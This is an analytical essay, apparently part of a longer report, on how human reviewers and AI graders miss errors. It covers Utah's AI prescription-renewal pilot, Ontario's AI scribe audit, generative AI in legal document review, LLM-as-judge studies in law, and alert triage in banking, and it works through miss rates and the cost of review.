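Monthly sampling won't close the gap quickly. Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes serious errors in two of them. A 5% sample would include one of those errors about once every ten months, and the reviewer would still have to notice it. The proposal also includes regular updates and training on clinical outcomes. After a substantial update, results from earlier patients are weaker evidence about the current system.

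In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good reason not to stop the first stage, but it doesn't answer the board's concern about the later ones. The department's letter says the pilot must show "consistent safety" before it moves to the next stage. The proposal names the measures, including how often the physician and the AI agree, but gives no figure the system must reach.

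Early results are reassuring but limited. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The update does not give the number of renewals or the rate of agreement with physicians, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

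Disagreements can reveal only the errors that a physician noticed, so the state would learn more if physicians judged at least some requests before seeing the AI's decision. Physicians may also lack the evidence they need. The AI can't measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, as a pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) points out, and a physician reading the transcript can't either.

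A better rule for loosening review would start from the error rate the state is willing to accept. To show that serious errors occur in fewer than one patient in 1,000, with reviewers who catch 65% of them, the pilot would need about 4,600 patients without a detected error. The company could test known dangers more cheaply by running hundreds of simulated cases with a dangerous drug interaction or a new symptom before any real patient depended on the answer. Review could then loosen sooner for low-risk drugs and continue for every blood thinner case.

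### The doctor who signs the note

AI scribes usually have a simpler design, in which the doctor who saw the patient reads, corrects and signs the draft. This design doesn't use a risk score to choose which notes get more attention.

To evaluate AI scribes, Ontario's procurement agency gave each bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals compared the resulting notes with what the speakers had said. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports how the 20 approved scribes performed.

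- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that there were "no masses found".
- Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one test, and six did so in both.

The 30% figure for incomplete notes that appeared in coverage of the audit counts only those last six.

Two recordings are too few to show that a particular scribe is reliable. A scribe that got the drug right both times could still get it wrong in up to 78% of notes, at 95% confidence. The results are more worrying taken together, but all the scribes were tested on the same recordings, so one hard-to-hear drug name could explain many of the wrong drugs.

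The agency also set no minimum score for accuracy. Bidders needed 371 of 530 points, and accuracy was worth 20, so a scribe could score zero for accuracy and still win approval. Vendors produced their notes offline, so they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. The agency has agreed to set minimum scores in future and to study whether scribes can require doctors to confirm they have reviewed a note. It rejected the auditor's advice to give accuracy more weight.

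Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objects that the audit describes scribes from 2024 and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. Newer scribes are probably better, though the 2026 census by Fox and colleagues still found allergy and medication errors in commercial products. His point about review matters more, because the design depends on clinicians reviewing the notes and the procurement never tested whether they would.

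The American pilot in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* came closer to testing it. At the University of California, Davis, physicians rated 356 of the 7,545 notes that an AI scribe drafted in July and August 2024. They reported omissions in 18% of those drafts and invented content in 11.5%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they found an error that posed a serious risk if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly included an instruction for the patient to start aspirin, and another left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed.

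If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 (5.3%) had a serious error. At that rate, the break-even cost of a miss in the worked example falls from $10,875 to about $2,000, so it is easy to justify having a clinician read every note.

The true rate could be higher, because physicians can't report errors they overlook. They rated notes from their own visits, typically about four hours later, and had to rely on memory to notice omissions. If they noticed only a third of the serious errors, as the physicians in the message study did, about 16% of drafts would have had one. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since the physicians were volunteers and most rated fewer notes than the researchers asked for.

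The pilot measured errors in the drafts but not how many remained after the doctor signed. The only evidence about that comes from the editing records. Physicians left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unchanged. Many of these may have needed no edits, since 68% of the rated drafts had no reported problem, but the records don't show which unchanged notes were good or whether a doctor read them carefully. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. A hospital could start by checking the notes of the physicians who change least.

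### How each design would discover a miss

| Design | Who checks a case | How a miss could come to light |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One radiologist, or two for the highest risk score | A doctor diagnoses the cancer before the next screening |
| Utah pilots | A physician at first, later only for sampled or escalated cases | A reviewer, pharmacist or patient objects, or someone reports harm |
| AI scribes | The doctor who signs the note | Someone later notices that the record is wrong |

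A missed breast cancer is usually diagnosed later, when the tumour grows and the patient sees a doctor. That diagnosis doesn't depend on the radiologist admitting a mistake, so MASAI could compare misses under two screening arrangements, although it needed more than 100,000 women and two years of follow-up.

Harm from a bad renewal is harder to trace. A patient who bleeds after an unsuitable renewal of a blood thinner may go to a hospital that doesn't know an AI system approved it, and Doctronic has to report only the harm it learns of. Utah could link the pilot to hospital records and compare its patients with people whose doctors renewed the same drugs. But if serious harm were as common as interval cancers in MASAI's standard group, there would be about two cases among 1,250 patients, far too few for a comparison.

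An allergy left out of a patient's record may cause no harm for years. If another doctor eventually prescribes penicillin, the record will contain no sign that the patient once mentioned the allergy. Someone has to look for such errors to learn how often signing doctors miss them, because waiting for harm won't reveal this.

If patients agree to let the hospital keep the recordings, a second clinician could compare them with a random sample of drafts and signed notes. The clinician would count the failures in the drafts and how many of them the first doctor missed. At half an hour per note and the worked example's rate of $15 for ten minutes, reviewing 356 notes would cost about $16,000. With 5.3% of drafts seriously wrong, the sample would contain about 19 failures. If ten survived signing, the 95% confidence interval for the doctors' miss rate would run from 32% to 73%. Though wide, that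 interval would rule out the possibility that doctors catch nearly every failure before signing.

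## Legal and financial designs that combine machine and expert review

For at least 15 years, lawyers have been rereading samples of documents to see what the first reviewers missed. In US litigation, each side must hand over the documents that the other has validly requested, known as *responsive* documents. Missing one can deprive the other side of evidence that would have decided the case. Reading everything can take a team of lawyers months.

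In the best-known early comparison, from 2011, Maura Grossman, a lawyer, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, analysed results from a public test of document searches. On average, reviews in which people worked with software found 77% of the relevant documents, compared with 59% for purely manual reviews, but that difference could have been due to chance. The software-assisted reviews clearly produced fewer false alarms and required far less reading, since people looked at only about 2% of the documents.

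### Generative AI against a review team

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave LLP published a similar comparison for generative AI. Its lawyers ran two reviews of about 45,000 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. A document was responsive only if it contained evidence that someone had complied with, broken or recklessly disregarded US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. In one review, a generative AI tool called Relativity aiR classified the documents. In the other, 24 people worked with active learning, older software that learns from reviewers' decisions.

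| | Generative AI | Review team |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of human work | 18 | 1,123 |
| Responsive documents found (recall) | 88% | 64% |
| Responsive documents missed | 12% | 36% |
| Selected documents that were responsive (precision) | 29% | 39% |
| Discarded documents that were responsive (elusion) | 1% | 3% |

One expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either review's decisions, and the expert's decisions were treated as correct. The expert marked 73 documents as responsive. Of these, the AI missed about nine and the team missed about 26. With so few responsive documents, the 95% confidence interval for the AI's miss rate is wide, from about 6% to 22%.

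The AI raised more false alarms. Its recall and precision imply that it selected about 10,000 of the 45,000 documents, while the team selected about 5,400. Reading everything the AI selected would take lawyers another 200 hours at a hypothetical pace of 50 documents an hour. The total would still be less than a fifth of the team's hours, with a third as many misses.

This was only one team, and a better one might have missed less. The reviewers worked for the e-discovery company Cimplifi, and according to Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026), they didn't know they were in a study. That makes the comparison more realistic, because people who know they're being tested may read more carefully.

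Relativity, which sells the AI tool, calls the study independent on its page *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, but neither that page nor Redgrave's own account names a funder. Relativity also makes the active-learning software in the comparison, but it uses the results to advertise the newer AI tool.

The team had estimated its recall at 100% from its own elusion test. In *Gen AI TAR*, an analysis for the trade publication Legal IT Insider, Cameron writes that the reviewers' mistakes also trained the software, because documents they wrongly marked as not responsive became examples of what to leave out.

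The expert made mistakes too. After the blind review, he looked again at 151 documents that he had rejected and the AI had selected, this time with access to the AI's reasons. He changed ten to responsive and, according to Cameron, six more to borderline. If the ten changes were right, he had originally missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%, about the same as the AI's measured miss rate.

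Redgrave presents these changes as a benefit of using AI as a second reader. Cameron objects that no other expert judged whether the AI's reasons were correct or only persuasive. No one tested whether the AI could also have persuaded the expert to reverse his decision on documents he had rightly marked as responsive. The expert stood by his decision on 135 of the 151, so he wasn't simply deferring to the AI. But reviewing only the AI's apparent false alarms could only improve its score, as happened when ophthalmologists re-examined disputed eye photographs.

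Robert Keeling, who led the Redgrave study, also helped run an earlier test of the same tool on 1,600 documents from a client's past case. The AI had a recall of 83.9% and a precision of 84.7%, but its results were more mixed when it assigned documents to particular legal issues. The test compared the AI with the original human reviewers, so its recall measures agreement with them. If those reviewers missed as much as the opioid team did, some of the AI's apparent false alarms were documents the reviewers had overlooked.

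### A court that didn't ask for the miss rate

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case brought by LinkedIn Premium subscribers, LinkedIn used 25 search strings to select documents and then used Relativity aiR to identify the responsive ones. People checked samples from each category of result. The subscribers asked the court to order LinkedIn to disclose its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the AI.

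The judge refused in an order filed on 1 July 2026. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) explains that courts dislike "discovery on discovery", meaning demands to inspect how the other side searched. A party must first identify a specific deficiency, and the size of the collection (204,444 documents) did not count as one.

DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on responsiveness. The court accepted that use mostly without comment, because the subscribers hadn't challenged it and the judge didn't question it. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) argues that the court was right to apply the ordinary standards of reasonableness and proportionality, since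 generative AI is another prediction engine in a process that lawyers already know how to validate.

Treating AI like other methods seems fair, given how much the human team missed in the Redgrave study. But the ordinary standard is weak for every method, because the subscribers needed evidence of missing documents before they could obtain the figures that might have provided that evidence. By contrast, the court in the Uber litigation had required the company to disclose its recall. Parties can avoid the problem by agreeing on disclosure before the review starts. ACEDS's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) cites *James v. Cerebras Systems*, in which the parties negotiated a protocol that treats generative AI as its own category of review.

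Any recall figure also has to count the responsive documents that the search strings miss, because the AI never sees them. If the strings capture 80% of the responsive documents and the AI finds 88% of those, its recall in the Redgrave study, the whole process finds about 70%. Even a perfect measurement of the AI's recall would leave out the 20% that the strings missed.

Lawyers are more cautious about *privilege*, which protects confidential legal communications from disclosure. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026), many still have people check documents for privilege one at a time, because software hasn't been as effective at finding privileged documents as responsive ones. Missing a privileged document is also harder to fix. A company can hand over an overlooked responsive document later. If it hands over a privileged one by mistake, a court can order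 the document's return, but the other side's lawyers will still know what they read. The same AI tool could therefore be good enough to make the final decision on responsiveness but serve only as a first screen for privilege.

### Legal work without a yes or no

Document review is unusually easy to measure because the list of documents is fixed, each document is either responsive or not, and an expert can label a random sample. Cameron argues that the Redgrave results therefore provide no support for using AI to write summaries, chronologies or case narratives, although the same software offers them.

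Omissions are the hardest errors to measure. A lawyer can count the wrong dates in a chronology by checking each one, but can count the missing events only after someone decides which events belonged there. Citations don't solve this. Cameron credits Grossman with the point that a citation shows that the software consulted the right document, not that it understood the document correctly.

One option is to ask a model for an overall grade. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Three AI models each wrote a judgment in an exam case. The official committee marked the judgments, and GPT-4o marked them separately using the committee's criteria and a correct legal analysis. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

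| Writer of the judgment | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee's marks for legal provisions, out of 30 | GPT-4o's marks for legal provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o would have passed all three judgments, but the committee would have failed them. Their faults included citations of provisions that don't exist, which a lookup in the statute would have caught, and real provisions applied to the wrong point, which takes legal knowledge to notice. The committee's marks for language were fairly similar to GPT-4o's, and even committee members at first found the best-written judgment convincing.

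Three texts are too few to establish a miss rate, and GPT-4o is an old model. Still, if a grader missed 30% of such failures and its misses were independent, it would have only about a 3% chance of missing all three.

The models did much better at extracting procedural facts. On 101 cases, GPT-4.1 averaged 98.6% accuracy on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the appellant had notified the public body. But only 4% of the appeals were late, so there were about four chances to miss a late one. In a safer design, the model would extract the dates, and code would calculate the deadline and send any late or borderline appeal to a lawyer.

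Other studies of model graders in law mostly measure agreement. In *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark for writing appeal judgments, four legal experts checked a model grader on 50 cases. Kappa was 0.452 for whether the appeal succeeded, and correlations for other qualities ranged from 0.453 for facts to 0.770 for the verdict. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), which covers 30 human-rights cases, several models reached no more than fair agreement with one expert and often disagreed with each other about the same case. These figures are too low to justify relying on a model alone, and they don't measure which way the models erred.

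### One legal point at a time

A more promising method breaks the answer into separate points. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, interviewed four lawyers about how they review each other's work. The lawyers said they check individual assertions against the source and then look for anything missing. The researchers, from the legal AI company Robin AI and Amazon Web Services, wrote a prompt that makes a model do the same.

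The model divides an answer about a contract into points and labels each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant. It then lists any important points the answer left out as missing. In one example, an answer about payment terms had two correct points and one irrelevant one, but omitted that the supplier could suspend services if the customer paid late. The answer scored 100% for correctness because it contained no errors, but its recall was 67% because it included only two of the three points it should have.

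LeMAJ's correctness scores correlated with the lawyers' scores at only 0.26 on the company's own contracts, but at 0.70 on a public set, where no other automated method exceeded about 0.20. The public set may have been easier to score because the researchers had added 20 wholly or partly incorrect answers. Nearly all the original answers were correct, which leaves little variation for any grader to match.

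The rarity of errors also made accuracy misleading. In one test, the lawyers had labelled 24 of 2,144 points incorrect. A small model trained on lawyers' labels scored 82% on the study's measure of accuracy but labelled no points incorrect. Another version, trained with extra invented errors, scored less than two percentage points lower and labelled 23 points incorrect, but the totals don't show how many of those were among the lawyers' 24.

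Enguehard and colleagues also used the scores to decide which answers lawyers should read. On 150 answers from the public set, the system cleared 51 and sent 99 to a lawyer, which reduced one reviewer's time from 8.25 hours to an estimated 5.45. Lawyers who checked the cleared answers gave them an average correctness score of 0.96. That average could mean that two of the 51 answers were completely wrong, or that eight had a minor error. A firm would need to know how serious the errors were before letting the system clear answers on topics such as liability caps.

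Dividing answers into points also helped people agree on correctness. Two lawyers agreed 77% of the time when they scored an answer as a whole and 88% of the time when they scored each point. Their agreement on relevance, a score that also reflects omissions, rose only from 53% to 54%. Cameron's objection therefore still applies to the hardest part of the task, which is agreeing on what an answer needs to include.

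### What "false negative" means

Model graders can do well when an official answer largely settles the question. For *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected questions about South Korean fire-safety law and the National Fire Agency's replies. GPT-4o answered the questions, then graded its own answers against those replies. Two of the researchers graded the same answers. They weren't lawyers, but they had the official replies and the relevant law, and they agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.88).

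GPT-4o's verdicts matched the human ones 88.3% of the time, with 10.8% "false negatives". As in the Mayo Clinic test, a "positive" is a correct answer, so the false negatives were correct answers that GPT-4o marked wrong, which are false alarms rather than missed failures.

| Share of all answers | People accepted it | People rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o accepted it | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o rejected it | 10.8% | 27.1% |

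People rejected 28% of the answers. GPT-4o passed about 3% of these (0.9% of all answers), which is its miss rate. It rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted (10.8% of all answers), which is its false-alarm rate. GPT-4o is a strict grader, which is better than a lenient one when a wrong answer could leave a building without sprinklers.

Many of the false alarms occurred because the AI's answer gave more detail than the short official reply. The misses included generic answers that left out a necessary detail, such as the ministry responsible. A live system wouldn't have an official reply to compare with, so the 3% is a poor guide to how often the same model would miss errors in new legal advice.

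The system that writes the answers can also fail when it lacks a relevant provision. Chae and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions that needed two linked provisions and gave the models only one of them. GPT-4o correctly identified these questions as unanswerable 72% of the time, while four other models did so only 43% to 54% of the time. Further training on legal texts made two of the models worse at this, although it improved their answers when they had both provisions. A grader that lacks the same provision could accept a model's guess, so code should first check that the system has retrieved every provision the cited one refers to.

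### Figures, alerts and advice

In finance, the right mix of graders depends on whether the AI system produces a figure, an alert or advice.

Exact checks, such as reconciling a report with the ledger, suit figures. A model grader can then read the commentary for claims that the figures don't support. An analyst reads the flagged passages and anything large enough to affect an investor's decision. Reconciliation misses errors that appear in both the report and the ledger. If someone booked a sale in the wrong quarter, the two will agree, and only a source outside the ledger, such as the contract, will reveal the error.

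Code or a statistical model screens every transaction for signs of fraud or money laundering, and analysts investigate the resulting alerts. A bank can add a model grader between these two steps to gather evidence, rank the alerts or close the ones that look harmless. Closing alerts saves the most work, but the grader could close one that involves real fraud or laundering before an analyst sees it.

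Financial advice needs more judgement. Code can compare a product's risk rating with the customer's recorded tolerance for risk. A model grader can check the conversation for facts missing from the record, such as the customer needing the money for a house next year. A qualified adviser then decides whether the product is suitable. Complaints are a poor check on advice because an unsuitable portfolio can make money for years in a rising market without anyone objecting.

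### Testing below the line

Banks use *below-the-line testing* to look for suspicious activity that their money-laundering alerts miss. Analysts investigate a sample of activity that fell just short of the alert threshold, as if it had triggered an alert. If they find suspicious cases, the threshold may be too high.

Suppose a rule flags customers who deposit more than $8,000 in cash in a week, and 5,000 customers a month deposit between $6,000 and $8,000 in a week. Analysts investigate a random 300 of those 5,000 and find six who should have been flagged. That 2% rate implies about 100 such customers a month, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37 to 215. Lowering the threshold to $6,000 would create 5,000 more alerts a month. If each alert cost $30, the extra alerts would cost $150,000 a month, or about $1,500 for each additional suspicious customer.

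The bank can compare that price with the cost of other ways to catch more suspicious customers. Even if the analysts had found none in 300, there could still be up to 50 a month in that band, by the 3/n rule.

This tests where the threshold is set, so it can't find launderers whose activity stays far from it. Someone who moves money through many small transfers between accounts might never come close to triggering a rule about cash deposits. To look for those cases, the bank has to sample some ordinary activity at random, follow up tips from outside the system, or plant simulated laundering patterns in test data.

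Adding a model grader creates another gap. Suppose the rules raise 10,000 alerts a month, the grader closes 6,000 of them, and 0.5% of those closed are suspicious. Those 30 cases were above the line, so below-the-line testing would not include them. The bank also has to sample the alerts that the grader closed, just as a law firm has to sample documents that its reviewers marked as not responsive.

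The analysts still decide whether activity looks suspicious enough to report, not whether a crime took place, and banks seldom learn what came of their reports. The measured miss rate is therefore the system's misses as a share of the cases that the bank's own analysts judged reportable.

### Rules for financial models

Bank supervisors were asking for checks on models long before generative AI. In 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It called for review by people independent of a model's developers, ongoing monitoring, and comparison of the model's results with actual outcomes, all of which would help reveal missed failures.

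The guidance defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates. A credit score clearly fits this definition, but a paragraph of AI-written advice may not. The Bank of England's 2023 principles on model risk, SS1/23, use a wider definition that includes qualitative output, so they are easier to apply to generative AI. Neither document sets a maximum miss rate.

A bank should treat a model grader as a model in its own right, whatever the legal definition of a model. Someone outside the team that wrote the grader's prompt should measure the grader's miss rate.

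Few miss rates for model graders in financial work are public. Even the Wells Fargo study of combined model scores didn't measure one. Banks have reasons not to disclose what their monitoring misses, since money launderers could use the information. A bank that wants a miss rate will probably have to measure its own. It could take 300 suitable recommendations and change one fact about each customer so that the advice becomes unsuitable.

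### When a mistake can still be undone

A miss costs less if someone is likely to discover it in time to fix it. If q is the chance of timely discovery, r is the cost of a correction and H is the harm when nobody corrects the failure, then the loss per miss is

$$L = qr + (1-q)H$$

Suppose a correction costs $300 and an uncorrected failure costs $50,000. If later checks discover 95% of failures in time, the average loss per miss is about $2,800. In the worked example, an expert should read every draft only if that loss exceeds $10,875, so the model grader alone is cheaper. If later checks discover only half, the average loss is about $25,000, and the expert should read everything. Expert review of every draft becomes the cheaper choice when the chance of timely discovery falls below about 79%.

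| Missed failure | Who might discover it, and when | What can still be done |
|---|---|---|
| An allergy left out of a clinical note | The patient or another doctor, perhaps years later | Correct the record, if nobody has prescribed the drug |
| A responsive document not handed over | The other side, if another document mentions it | Hand it over, unless the case has ended |
| A privileged document handed over | Either side, often soon afterwards | Demand it back, though the other side may have read it |
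| A wrong total in a financial report | The next reconciliation or audit | Correct and reissue the report |
| Unsuitable financial advice | The customer, often after a loss | Change the investments and pay compensation |
| Laundering that triggered no alert | The police or another bank, possibly never | Report it, though the money has probably gone |

Early discovery of an error helps only if it comes before the harm. A court or an opposing lawyer may quickly notice an invented case in a brief, but by then the lawyer has already filed the brief, and the discovery leads to the penalty. For citations, q should include only the errors that someone catches before filing.

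Slow discovery also lets a fault repeat. A fault in an AI system that causes one failure a day will cause about 30 failures if a monthly reconciliation reveals it, and about 365 if discovery takes a year. An undiscovered fault continues until someone replaces the system, and until then the organisation's records make the system look safe.

A finance team with a good monthly reconciliation can therefore leave most routine figures to code and spend its analysts' time on the commentary. A law firm can let AI decide which documents are responsive if an expert measures the misses across the whole process, but it has more reason to pay people to check for privilege. For laundering alerts and missing allergies, where ordinary events may never reveal a miss, an organisation needs to keep paying experts to look for failures among the cases its graders have passed.
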